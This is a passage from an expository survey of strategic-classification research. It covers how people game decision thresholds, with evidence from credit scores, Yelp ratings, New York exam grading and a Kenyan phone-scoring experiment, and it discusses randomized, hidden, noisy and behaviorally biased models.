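which is what the agent would have gained, net of cost, by responding to f. Since detours don't save money, nobody gains by moving under g. Qualified agents may have a lower chance of acceptance than before, but the loss is never more than the cost they save. Unqualified agents' chances don't rise, so accuracy for them can't fall.

Under a common threshold, a group with higher costs has a higher burden. If the decision-maker can instead design a separate randomized rule for each group, the best possible efficiency is at least as high for the group with higher costs, because higher costs allow the probability of acceptance to rise more steeply.

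*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* uses random thresholds to make costs more equal between similar people. With a fixed threshold, two nearly identical people can face very different costs. One is just within reach and incurs a cost almost equal to the full value of acceptance, while the other is just out of reach and incurs none. Drawing the threshold at random from a range evens out their expected costs, and linear programming can find the most accurate distribution that keeps the differences within a chosen limit. Agents in that model respond to the threshold actually drawn, so they still incur the cost of reaching it. For rational agents, the original unfairness is also smaller than the difference in costs suggests, because the cost of getting in cancels nearly all of the benefit and leaves the person who just gets in hardly better off than the one who stays out.

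The main difficulty with Braverman and Garg's solution is that the decision-maker must keep its promise to randomize. Once nobody games, the decision-maker sees everyone's true features and could make fewer errors by accepting exactly those who are more likely than not to be qualified. Applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomized classifier that is more accurate than the best fixed one gives the decision-maker this incentive to break the promise. The law may also require identical applicants to get identical decisions. And when many colleges recruit from the same pool, an applicant's overall chance depends on how many of them randomize, and each college gains little from randomizing itself.

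"The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification" suggests making the features noisier instead of relying on the decision-maker's promise to ignore information. This could be done by restricting what the decision-maker may see, since it can't use information it doesn't have. In the paper's constructed examples, suitable noise can make a fixed classifier more accurate after gaming, and equally accurate for two groups with different costs of gaming.

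## Perfect rationality: what it predicts for a population and what is observed

The optimal thresholds in the last section are right only if agents respond exactly as the standard model predicts. Jagadeesan and colleagues tested that prediction on whole populations instead of single agents. They use the term "aggregate response" for the distribution of features and labels after everyone has responded. They argue that perfectly rational agents would give this distribution a shape that real data often lack.

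### A pile at the threshold and a gap below it

Suppose a college's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, and the college publishes a threshold of 10. If each applicant has a reach of 2 points, everyone who started between 8 and 10 moves to exactly 10. A tenth of all applicants then have exactly 10 points, and nobody has between 8 and 10.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, rational agents pile up like this whenever a positive share of them move. Under a valid cost, an agent either keeps its features or moves to the boundary of the accepted region. That boundary has zero volume, and a continuous distribution can't put a positive share of agents on a set with zero volume. The aggregate response is therefore either discontinuous or the same as the original distribution.

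The pile remains when costs differ between agents, because an agent's cost affects whether it moves but not where it stops. If the applicants' reaches are spread evenly between 0 and 2 points, half of those who start 1 point short now stay put, but the other half still stop at exactly 10.

The gap below the threshold is less robust. Jagadeesan and colleagues write that it persists when agents' costs differ, but this is true only if every agent has some minimum reach. In the example, a tenth of the applicants who are 0.2 points short stay where they are. The number of applicants therefore falls gradually to zero as the score approaches 10, so no range of scores is empty.

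Approximate best responses have the opposite effect, spreading out the pile but keeping the gap. Suppose a place is worth 1, each point costs 0.5, and applicants settle for anything within 0.1 of their best payoff. Those who move to get in may go up to 0.2 points too far, so they finish between 10 and 10.2. An applicant who starts just below 10 would still move, because staying there would lose nearly the full value of a place. Only applicants who would gain less than 0.1 from getting in might stay put or stop short, and they all start at least 1.8 points below 10, so nobody finishes between 8.2 and 10.

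### Credit scores and restaurant ratings

For lending, Jagadeesan and colleagues point to a 2003 data set of FICO scores, American credit scores that run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan, so under the standard model the distribution should have a spike at 620 and a gap below it. Instead, it looks continuous over the whole range.

They acknowledge that lenders may use other features and different cutoffs, but maintain that the data rule out standard agents responding to a single threshold on the credit score. A smooth histogram of credit scores is still consistent with perfectly rational borrowers if lenders combine the scores with income. In the college example, every applicant who moves finishes with 10 points, but their coursework marks differ, so a histogram of points would show a spike while a histogram of coursework marks might look smooth.

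Differences between lenders' cutoffs could also hide the pile. If 50 lenders each chose a different cutoff between 601 and 650, the borrowers who raised their scores to qualify would be spread across 50 scores. And if few borrowers had the means to raise their scores, the pile would be small at any cutoff.

Restaurant ratings are a cleaner test. The review site Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so 3.24 appears as 3 stars and 3.26 as 3.5. *Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) used this rounding to measure the effect of a higher displayed rating. Restaurants just above and just below a cutoff should be about equally good, so a difference in how often they sell out must come from the displayed stars. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, which also used the cutoffs,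 found that an extra whole star raised revenue by 5 to 9%, but had no effect for chains.

Independent restaurants therefore have a good reason to get over a cutoff, and some could do it with fake reviews. But Jagadeesan and colleagues report that Anderson and Magruder found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the cutoffs.

Extra features can't explain this, because the average rating alone determines the stars. Multiple cutoffs can't either, because restaurants should still pile up just above each one. A better explanation is that restaurants can't control their average precisely. If a restaurant has 20 reviews with an average of 3.2, one fake five-star review raises the average to about 3.29, well past the cutoff of 3.25. Later genuine reviews then change it again. Most owners may also find faking reviews too risky or dishonest, which the standard model represents as a cost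 above the reward.

### Exams graded by the students' own teachers

Scores on New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, clearly piled up at the passing marks. To graduate, students needed at least 55 or 65 points out of 100 in five core subjects, depending on the diploma and when they entered high school. For most of the period that *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) covers, teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Education, reports that students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history.

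Dee and colleagues analyzed 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2003 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs and compared it with the actual number of scores near the cutoffs. They estimated that teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or 6% of all exams.

The teachers had the information and control that the standard model requires. They had the charts for converting raw points into final scores, and in math and science they could usually award enough partial credit to reach the cutoffs of 55 or 65 exactly. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four to the final score, so a 63 became a 67. English scores therefore bunched across a few values above the cutoff.

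Teachers left more than half of the marginal scores alone, so the range below each cutoff was thinner but not empty. Differing costs could explain this, as with the applicants whose reaches varied. Teachers raised 24% of marginal scores at schools at the 10th percentile and 56% at schools at the 90th.

The teachers' rewards are harder to fit into the model. In one experiment, schools could earn up to $3,000 per union-represented staff member if they met targets that depended partly on these exams. Teachers at those schools raised 41% of marginal scores, compared with 44% in the control group. Dee and colleagues think many teachers simply wanted to help their students.

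In 2011 the state stopped schools from regrading exams that had scored just below the cutoff, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading, and the manipulation disappeared. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude from the smooth distribution of scores that the standard model can't describe how students respond.

But students couldn't control their scores the way teachers could. Only graders had the conversion charts, and Dee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for a student to aim for an exact score. A student decides how much to study, but luck on the day also affects the score, so the distribution of scores would be smooth even if every student chose the best possible amount of study. The standard model's assumption that students can pick their features exactly is wrong, but these data don't show that students make bad decisions.

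### The phone experiment in Kenya

The remaining evidence comes from Nairobi, where some lenders use apps that score borrowers on how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people to use it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants each week according to what the app recorded.

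People responded clearly to some simple offers. They sent about 25 more texts a week for each US cent offered per text message. They called about one more person for every two cents offered per person called during working hours. The effects of paying for missed calls were less certain.

In a harder task, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. In one version, each call they made added 0.625 cents to their pay, each text they sent took away 0.395 cents, and each text they received added 0.065 cents. The table shows how behavior changed, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is calculated from the costs that Björkegren and colleagues estimated, assuming that participants respond optimally.

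| Weekly behavior | Rule hidden | Rule shown | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) | +1.1 |
| Texts sent | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) | −11.3 |
| Texts received | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) | +1.7 |

Pay in this experiment rose steadily with the app's prediction, with no decision boundary, so the results can't show whether people would cluster at a cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that agents both overshoot and undershoot the boundary, even when they can see the rule.

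The results also don't rule out exact best responses. When participants could see the rule, all three changes were within about 1.2 standard errors of the best response. But they were also within about 1.3 standard errors of zero, so these numbers alone can't distinguish perfectly rational people from people who did nothing.

Prediction errors give better evidence that people responded. Showing participants the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, averaged over three traits that the app tried to predict. Björkegren and colleagues also used their model of rational agents to design a rule that relies less on behavior that is easy to change, such as texting. This rule had 13% less error than the ordinary one when participants could see the rules and 5% less when they couldn't, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to gaming.

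Real borrowers have options that the experiment left out. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an ethnographic study of credit scoring in Nairobi, mentions borrowers who change SIM cards or refinance their digital loans by borrowing elsewhere. A model that includes only the cost of adjusting each feature can easily miss these moves.

### A few agents who never respond

Many decision-makers respond to gaming by retraining the classifier on the latest data. This process settles only if it reaches a stable classifier, one that retraining leaves unchanged. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider agents with a single feature, where a higher value always means a higher likelihood of being qualified. A randomly chosen share p of agents never change their feature, and the rest follow the standard model. A stable threshold exists if p is 0 or 1, but not if p is between 0 and 1.

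The proof shows that every threshold can be improved on the data it produces:

- Suppose agents who start at the threshold are more likely to be qualified than not. The only agents just below it are those who never respond, since the others have moved up. They too are more likely to be qualified than not, so the decision-maker gains by lowering the threshold slightly to accept them.
- Suppose agents who start at the threshold are no more likely to be qualified than not. Those who moved up to it started even lower, so most of them are unqualified. The decision-maker gains by raising the threshold slightly to reject them all.
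- If the threshold is so low that everyone already passes, nobody moves, and the decision-maker gains by rejecting the agents with the lowest values.

When everyone responds, the first argument fails because there is nobody just below the threshold to accept. The standard model's stable thresholds depend on this gap below the threshold.

In the earlier example, where likelihoods were spread evenly and agents would raise theirs by up to 0.25, a threshold of 0.7 was stable. If 1% of agents never respond, the decision-maker sees a few of them between 0.5 and 0.7, most of them qualified, and lowers the threshold to 0.5 to accept them. The other agents now raise their likelihoods only to 0.5, and most of those who do so are unqualified, so the next retraining puts the threshold just above them. Agents then move up to the new threshold, and the cycle repeats until the threshold is almost 0.625.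 About half of the agents gathered at the threshold are then qualified, so the decision-maker no longer gains by rejecting them and lowers the threshold to 0.5 again. If half of the agents never responded, the threshold would rise only to about 0.60 before dropping.

Jagadeesan and colleagues simulated retraining with 100,000 agents. Half were qualified, with feature values centered on 1, and half were unqualified, with values centered on 0. The threshold settled when all the agents responded to it, but swung widely when just 1% did not.

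A decision-maker who ignored tiny gains could avoid much of this. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 appears to correct only 4 decisions in 10,000, but accuracy falls from 74.7% to 68.8% once agents respond. If 20% of agents never respond, the apparent gain is 0.8 percentage points, which gives the decision-maker a stronger reason to lower the threshold.

The proof also relies on a single feature that always rises with the likelihood of being qualified. With several features, the decision-maker can change the weights as well as the threshold, and Jagadeesan and colleagues don't prove that stability fails in that case.

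### Why the standard model gives the highest threshold

Their third result compares the standard model with every other model of agents' behavior, again with one feature, that meets two conditions:

- no agent spends more on changing its features than acceptance is worth;
- lowering the threshold never makes the decision worse for any agent.

They also assume that qualified and unqualified agents who start with the same features respond the same way on average. In all these models, the most accurate threshold is no higher than in the standard model.

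To see why, let m be the feature value at which an agent is as likely to be qualified as not. The standard model's best threshold, t, is the highest one that an agent starting at m would find worth reaching. For agents who start below m, reaching t or any higher threshold isn't worthwhile, so by the first condition they are rejected at both. By the second condition, any agent above m who is accepted at a higher threshold would also be accepted at t. So t accepts at least as many of the agents who are more likely to be qualified than not, and none of the others, which makes it at least as accurate as any higher threshold.

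The social burden rises with the threshold, so it is also highest in the standard model. In the example with evenly spread likelihoods, if half the agents never respond, the best threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.625 and the burden falls from 0.56 to 0.33.

Real people may break the second condition. A student who would study hard if the pass mark were 70 might study too little if it were 60, and fail.

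Jagadeesan and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that a decision-maker choosing among plausible models shouldn't pick the one that burdens people most. The argument is persuasive if agents respond less well than the standard model assumes, because the model's threshold is then both less accurate and higher than it needs to be. But if agents do respond that well, assuming otherwise would make the decisions worse. A decision-maker who wants to reduce the burden can openly choose a lower threshold and accept the loss of accuracy, as Milli and colleagues recommend, without changing the model of how agents behave.

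### Agents who aim at the wrong threshold

The alternative that Jagadeesan and colleagues propose is called noisy response. Each agent responds perfectly, but to a classifier that differs slightly from the real one. If θ stands for the numbers that define the classifier, such as its weights and threshold, the agent chooses the features x' that maximize

γ f_{θ+η}(x') − c(x, x').

Here η is a random error, drawn separately for each agent from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It can represent an agent's misunderstanding of the rule, limited control over their features or lack of information. Jagadeesan and colleagues put the error in the agent's target because adding it to the final features could make agents spend more than acceptance is worth.

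Suppose applicant A, who has 8.8 points, knows the college's weights but misjudges its threshold of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A's reach is 2 points, so A will try for any threshold up to 10.8. Four things can happen:

- A thinks that 8.8 points are already enough, changes nothing and is rejected (12%).
- A aims for a score between 8.8 and 10, pays for the change and is rejected anyway (38%).
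- A aims for a score between 10 and 10.8 and gets in (29%).
- A thinks that the threshold is above 10.8 and doesn't try (21%).

Since applicants aim for different scores, the pile spreads into a hump on both sides of the threshold, and some applicants remain where the gap would have been. With one feature and a common reach R, the density of agents who finish at z is

p(z) · Pr[perceived threshold is not between z and z + R] + q(z) · Pr[z − R ≤ x ≤ z],

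where p is the density of agents' original features and q is the density of the thresholds they perceive. The first term covers agents who start at z and stay there. The second covers agents who think that the threshold is z and can afford to reach it. Both terms change smoothly with z, so the jump disappears.

This smoothness restores a weaker kind of stability. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if the aggregate response changes smoothly enough with the classifier, at least one classifier is locally stable, meaning that on the data it produces, either no small change to it would lower the error rate or the slope of the error rate is zero. The proof treats a small retraining step as a continuous function from classifiers to classifiers, and such a function must leave some classifier unchanged. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had used the same idea for published forecasts. Adding agents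 who never respond keeps the response smooth, so a locally stable classifier still exists. In the simulation with 100,000 agents, noisy responses greatly reduced the swings.

A stable classifier may exist without retraining ever reaching it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that says when it will. After k rounds of retraining, the distance from the stable classifier is at most

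(sβ/a)ᵏ

times the starting distance. Here s is how strongly the data respond to a change in the classifier, β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and a is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If sβ/a is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. If it is 1 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee. It also doesn't apply to the error rate itself, which changes in jumps instead of curving.

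Retraining can fail even when everyone responds smoothly and optimally. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a payment rule like the one in their experiment, in which pay rose steadily with a predicted score. When they retrained the rule on only the latest data, it kept alternating between a high and a low weight on a behavior that was easy to change. Retraining on all past data worked better, but the rule came close to equilibrium only after people had responded to over 1,000 different versions of it.

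### Is the burden really lower?

Noisy response meets both conditions of the highest-threshold result, so with one feature, its best threshold is never higher than the standard model's. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that its social burden is strictly lower if the cost is proportional to distance. In their simulations, more noise lowered both the threshold and the burden.

Part of this reduction comes from an odd property of the model. However small the errors are, half of the agents think the threshold is lower than it is. If these agents start below the real threshold, they are never accepted. In the example with evenly spread likelihoods, even a tiny error reduces the best threshold from 0.75 to about 0.625, as if half of the agents never responded.

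Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the standard model as the limit of theirs as the noise disappears. The agents' features do approach those in the standard model, but the number of agents accepted does not, because half of those clustered around the threshold fall just below it, however small the noise. Real applicants who knew that they might be slightly wrong would probably aim a little higher to be safe.

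A lower social burden also doesn't mean that applicants are better off. The measure counts only the least cost of being accepted, so it leaves out A's 38% chance of bearing the cost of a change and being rejected anyway.

A decision-maker needs to know σ to use the model. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a random sample of agents how they perceive the classifier and measuring how much their answers vary. This survey could detect misunderstandings, but not limited control, such as when luck affects a student's exam result.

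They also give a limit on the harm from a wrong estimate s of the true σ. With m features, the error rate rises by at most

√( m |σ² − s²| / min(σ², s²) ).

If σ is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, this limit is 46 percentage points even with one feature. The actual harm would probably be much smaller, but the formula guarantees little unless the estimate is extremely accurate.

The decision-maker must also know the cost function, which can require an experiment like the one in Kenya. Asking experts may be a cheaper way to estimate it roughly. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 177 people, including researchers and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to payments for changing their phone use. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs, although respondents generally underestimated how hard the behavior was to change.

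## Agents who do not know the classifier or misjudge it

Noisy response treats all of an agent's mistakes about the classifier as one random error, but these mistakes can have two different causes. If a bank keeps its rule secret, applicants have to guess it, and the bank can solve this problem by publishing the rule. Applicants may still misread the published rule.

### Guessing a hidden rule from examples

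A German project collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions this case and examines what a decision-maker gains by hiding a rule that people will still try to work out.

Their decision-maker chooses a classifier f that allows for gaming by agents who know it exactly, and then keeps it secret. Each agent sees the features and decisions of m past cases, fits a classifier f̂ to them, and plays a best response to f̂. The price of opacity is the increase in the error rate compared with publishing f:

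Pr[ h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x)) ] − Pr[ h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f(x)) ].

Suppose that college applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, that those who start with at least 10 are qualified, and that everyone has a reach of 2 points. If the college publishes a threshold of 12, it gets every decision right. Now suppose the college hides the threshold and all applicants guess 12.1. Those who start between 10 and 10.1 think it is out of reach and don't try, so the college wrongly rejects 0.5% of all applicants.

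If they guess 11.9 instead, the result is far worse. Applicants who start between 10 and 11.9 pay to reach 11.9 and are still rejected, and those between 11.9 and 12 do nothing because they think they already score high enough. The college wrongly rejects 10% of all applicants, although the guess is again off by only 0.1 points.

Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the agents whose decisions change, because there can be many more of them than there are agents on whose original features f and f̂ disagree. They prove that everyone in this set would be accepted under the published rule but is rejected under the hidden one. The reverse can't happen because agents never make a change that costs more than acceptance is worth to them, so an agent who reaches an accepted point by luck would also have been willing to move there knowing the rule.

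The price of opacity is therefore the share of agents who are qualified and shut out by secrecy, minus the share who are unqualified and shut out. It must be positive if secrecy shuts out more than twice as many agents as the published rule misclassifies. The published rule misclassifies every unqualified agent in the enlargement set, so in that case more than half of the set must be qualified.

Secrecy can improve accuracy if the rule is too lenient. Suppose the college uses a threshold of 10, which would admit everyone from 8 points up if it were public. If applicants guess 9.9, those who move stop short of 10 and are rejected, so every decision is right. If the college could count on this error, it would not need to raise its threshold. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision-maker who knows how agents' guesses depend on the rule can learn a good classifier, much as in the standard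 model. But they consider such knowledge unrealistic, since a firm that hides its rule usually can't tell what people will think it is.

### Simulated borrowers

Ghalme and colleagues first simulated agents with normally distributed scores, half of them qualified. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when each agent saw only a few examples. It leveled off at about 0.3 once they saw around 100, even though their guesses were by then almost exactly right. More examples make the error smaller, but an agent who aims even slightly too low still fails. (The paper says that the price can come close to 1 in this setting. In fact it can't exceed ½, because only half of the agents are qualified.)

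Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The features included available credit, the size of the loan and the length of the borrower's credit history. The label was whether the site's risk grade was B or better, so it reflects the site's forecast, not whether the borrower repaid. The requests are real, but the researchers simulated how borrowers would respond to a classifier.

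An ordinary linear classifier that nobody games was right 84% of the time, and Hardt and colleagues' algorithm was nearly as accurate when its rule was published. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw few examples, and by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With few examples, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified borrowers whom the published rule would have accepted.

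Prosper also had a social network, so each simulated borrower could learn from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have been approved without changing anything, but the rule had turned down all but one of her contacts. She misjudged the rule so badly that she changed her features and lost the loan. Another could have qualified by making changes that were worth the effort, but had too few connections to find this out.

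*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, by Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), focuses on such differences. According to Ghalme and colleagues, its model has a population of groups that each learn their own version of the scoring rule from their members, and a decision-maker who knows these versions.

This can put a group at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, the college gives 0.6 points per coursework mark and 0.8 per exam mark. Suppose applicants in one group can see each other's scores, but all of them got 5 in the exam. By comparing scores, they can work out what a coursework mark is worth, but not what an exam mark is worth. If they therefore work only on coursework, their reach falls from 2 points to 1.2. With a threshold of 12, they need to start with at least 10.8 points to get in, while applicants who know both weights need only 10.

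### Agents who know that they are unsure

The agents in Ghalme and colleagues' main model treat their guess as certain, but they would do much better if they left a small margin for error. For example, an applicant who guesses a threshold of 11.9 but aims for 12.1 will get in if they start at 10.1 or higher.

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) study agents who take their uncertainty into account. All agents share a prior π, which gives the probability that the decision-maker is using each possible classifier. The decision-maker may announce a set H of classifiers, which must include the real one. Agents then rule out all the others and raise the probability of each classifier h' in H to π(h')/π(H). With acceptance worth 1, an agent chooses the x' that maximizes

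Pr[ the classifier accepts x' ] − c(x, x').

A decision-maker can announce its exact classifier, say nothing, or release partial information that rules out some possible classifiers. For example, a lender might say that it doesn't consider collateral, or a technology firm might tell candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees.

This kind of uncertainty can stop gaming altogether. Suppose applicants think the college's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 8.5 and 11.5. Within this range, an extra point adds 1/3 to the chance of getting in but costs half the value of a place, so nobody tries to raise their score. The college can then use a threshold of 10 and get every decision right, and qualified applicants avoid the costs of a published threshold of 12.

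If the range is narrower than the reach of 2 points, each point within it is worth more than its cost, so applicants who move go to the top of the range, as if that were the published threshold. Cohen and colleagues derive both results for a uniform prior. The first result holds for the same reason as Braverman and Garg's result on random acceptance.

How hiding a threshold affects accuracy therefore depends partly on whether applicants realize how little they know. If they are confident in a guess that is slightly too low, they waste effort on changes that are too small, and the college loses qualified people. Applicants who know they are unsure may leave their features alone, which lets the college use a lower threshold.

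A college that keeps its threshold vague to prevent gaming may gradually lose that protection if it uses the same threshold every year, because each year's decisions give applicants more evidence about it. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) model this kind of learning in *Partial Fairness Awareness*. Their decision-maker publishes a list of possible fairness constraints, such as equal acceptance rates for different groups, but doesn't reveal which one it has chosen. Agents update their beliefs after each decision, and the paper proves that these beliefs converge to the truth.

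Cohen and colleagues also prove two results for agents with a single score. Both hold for any prior, as long as the real threshold is at least as high as the one that separates qualified from unqualified agents. Full disclosure minimizes the share of qualified agents who are rejected, and the classifier never accepts more unqualified agents under no disclosure than under full disclosure. This is consistent with Ghalme and colleagues' finding that hiding a rule can only exclude people.

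### A hint that works better than disclosure or silence

An example adapted from Cohen and colleagues shows how announcing partial information about a classifier can make it more accurate than announcing everything or nothing. A test is marked out of 100, and each extra mark costs an applicant 1% of the value of a place. Half of the applicants are unqualified and would get 30 without gaming, and the other half are qualified and would get 70. Even going from 30 to 100 costs less than a place is worth, so no published threshold can separate the two groups.

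The real threshold is 80. Applicants think it is 40 with probability 20%, 80 with probability 10% and 100 with probability 70%.

| The college's announcement | Applicants on 30 | Applicants on 70 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The threshold is 80" | Move to 80 and get in | Move to 80 and get in | 50% |
| None | Move to 100 and get in | Move to 100 and get in | 50% |
| "The threshold is 40 or 80" | Move to 40 and fail | Move to 80 and get in | 100% |

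After the hint, applicants think the threshold is 40 with probability two thirds and 80 with probability one third. An applicant on 30 can move to 40 at a cost of 0.1, which gives a two-thirds chance of a place and a net gain of about 0.57. Moving to 80 makes the place certain but costs 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5, so this applicant stops at 40. An applicant on 70 already has a two-thirds chance and moves to 80, because certainty costs only 0.1 more and adds a net gain of about 0.23.

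The hint is true, but it works by leading weaker applicants to spend resources on a change that can't succeed. It also relies on applicants not considering why the college chose it. If the college would give this hint only when the threshold was 80, an applicant who realized this would know the threshold exactly.

Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for an arbitrary prior, even when agents differ only in a single score. If agents consider n thresholds equally likely, an algorithm by Cohen and colleagues finds the best announcement in about n³ steps.

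### When the best response is hard to find

An agent who is unsure of the classifier also has a harder problem than one who knows it. With n possible classifiers, the agent has to choose which of the 2ⁿ combinations of them to satisfy. Cohen and colleagues suppose the agent has a tool that finds the lowest-cost features satisfying any given combination. They prove that even with two features and an ordinary distance cost, an agent may have to use this tool about 2ⁿ/√n times to find the best response with reasonable probability.

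In the proof, the agent has to find the one good combination among all those that contain half of the classifiers. Satisfying it gives the agent a small net gain, while satisfying any other gives a small net loss. A failed attempt doesn't indicate which combination is the good one. With 20 classifiers, there are 184,756 combinations of this size to search.

The agent's problem is much easier when the rules are linear. With two features, 20 straight lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions, and all points in a region satisfy the same rules, so the agent needs to check only the lowest-cost point in each region. With n rules and d features, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ, so this method is practical only when there are few features.

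### Misreading a published rule

Ebrahimi and colleagues consider agents who can see the classifier and know its threshold but misjudge how much each feature counts. These agents respond to the wrong weights but otherwise behave as in the standard model.

One form of this error comes from research on how people perceive probabilities, which finds that they tend to overestimate small ones and underestimate large ones. If there are two features whose weights add up to 1, and the first has weight z, the agent perceives that weight as

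exp(−(−ln z)ᵃ),

where a is between 0 and 1 and a lower value means a stronger bias. With a = 0.6, a weight of 0.8 looks like about 0.67, so the other feature's weight looks like 0.33 instead of 0.2.

In the college example, suppose applicants think that each coursework or exam mark is worth 0.7 points, when a coursework mark is really worth 0.6 and an exam mark 0.8. The college publishes a threshold of 10, and the cost of a change is half its Euclidean distance. Applicant A, with 8 for coursework and 5 for the exam, scores 8.8 but believes the score is 9.1. A therefore adds about 0.64 to each mark, reaches only 9.7 and is rejected. Applicant B, with 5 for coursework and 8 for the exam, scores 9.4 but also believes the score is 9.1. B makes the same change, reaches 10.3 and is admitted, but at a cost of about 0.45 when 0.3 would have been enough.

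As with noisy response, some agents do nothing when they would gain by changing their features. Others make changes they don't need, or change their features even though they can't reach the real threshold.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a decision-maker doesn't always benefit when people are bad at gaming. If the rule stays the same, misreading it, like secrecy, can only shut out agents who would otherwise have got in. Assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad, the decision-maker gains if most of those shut out are unqualified and loses if most are qualified.

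A decision-maker who knows about the bias and adjusts the rule for it may still do worse than with fully rational agents. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the decision-maker does worse while qualified agents as a group do better than they would if all agents were rational.

### Ten hours to prepare an application

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people misread weights in this way. In September 2024 they recruited 100 people online, with quotas for education and gender to match the US population, and paid them $16 an hour for a survey that took about five and a half minutes. (These details and the results below come from the study's October 2024 preprint.)

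Participants advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed the real weight of each feature. Some participants saw two features, a résumé and a cover letter, and others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or very unequal. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each hour after that by 1 point.

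| Version | Best possible answer | Everything on one feature | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With similar weights, 35 of 52 people found a best answer, but only 6 of 48 did with unequal weights. In the two-feature version with unequal weights, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but on average people spent about two hours too few on the résumé. With four features, they spent about four hours too few on the most important one. The best plan included no time on the LinkedIn profile, but 18 of the 24 people spent some on it.

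This is direct evidence that people with complete, truthful information about a rule can still fail to play a best response. It is weaker evidence that they misread the weights, because people who like to spread their effort would produce much the same pattern. Dividing the hours evenly was a correct answer in both versions with similar weights and a wrong one in both with unequal weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that some participants may have preferred not to neglect any feature.

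The most common mistake among participants who saw similar weights was to spend too long on the résumé, which started with a lower score than the cover letter. Misreading the weights wouldn't explain this. Participants were trying to raise a score as far as possible, not to reach a threshold, so the study can't show whether they would stop once they reached one.

### Fear of loss and distorted odds

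*Beyond Rational Illusion*, by Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), adds more kinds of bias. It uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. If p is the chance of acceptance that the agent expects after moving to x', the agent maximizes

w(p)(1 − r)^α − κ w(1 − p) r^β − κλ c(x, x')^β.

- The reference point r is the agent's rough idea of its chances before any change, such as 0.2 or 0.8. Acceptance counts as a gain of 1 − r and rejection as a loss of r, so rejection hurts more if the agent expected to get in.
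- The number κ represents loss aversion. Its default value of 2.25 makes losses, including the cost of changing features, count more than twice as much as gains.
- The function w distorts probabilities. With the default settings, a 5% chance feels like about 11%, and an 80% chance feels like about 68%.
- The powers α and β, set to 0.8 and 0.7, control how fast gains and losses grow with their size, and λ sets the overall weight of the cost.

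If α, β and κ are all 1 and w leaves probabilities unchanged, this becomes p − r − λc(x, x'). Since r is fixed before the agent chooses, the agent then behaves as in the standard model.

Suppose λ is 1 and a change turns certain rejection into certain acceptance. A standard agent would make the change at a cost of up to 1. With the default settings, a biased agent with a reference point of 0 would accept a cost of only about 0.31, and one with a reference point of 0.8 would accept about 0.97.

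A decision-maker who expects standard agents will then set the threshold too high, an error Lv and colleagues call over-defense. If the college publishes a threshold of 12 but its applicants all have a reference point of 0, their reach is about 0.63 points instead of 2, so the college wrongly rejects everyone who started between 10 and about 11.4.

The opposite error is under-defense, where agents change their features more than the decision-maker expects. Lv and colleagues illustrate it with agents who go further than necessary under a linear rule. But the rule accepts these agents whether they stop at the threshold or go past it, so under-defense does harm here only if agents make changes that a standard agent would not consider worthwhile. The formula allows for this if λ is low enough.

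Lv and colleagues trained one classifier for standard agents and another for biased ones, then compared them on six data sets, including ones on credit card defaults, incomes and spam. With simulated biased agents, the classifier for biased agents was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate. When a fifth of the agents were rational, its advantage was 4 to 9 points. When all were rational, it was about 3 points less accurate on one data set and within about a point of the other classifier on the rest.

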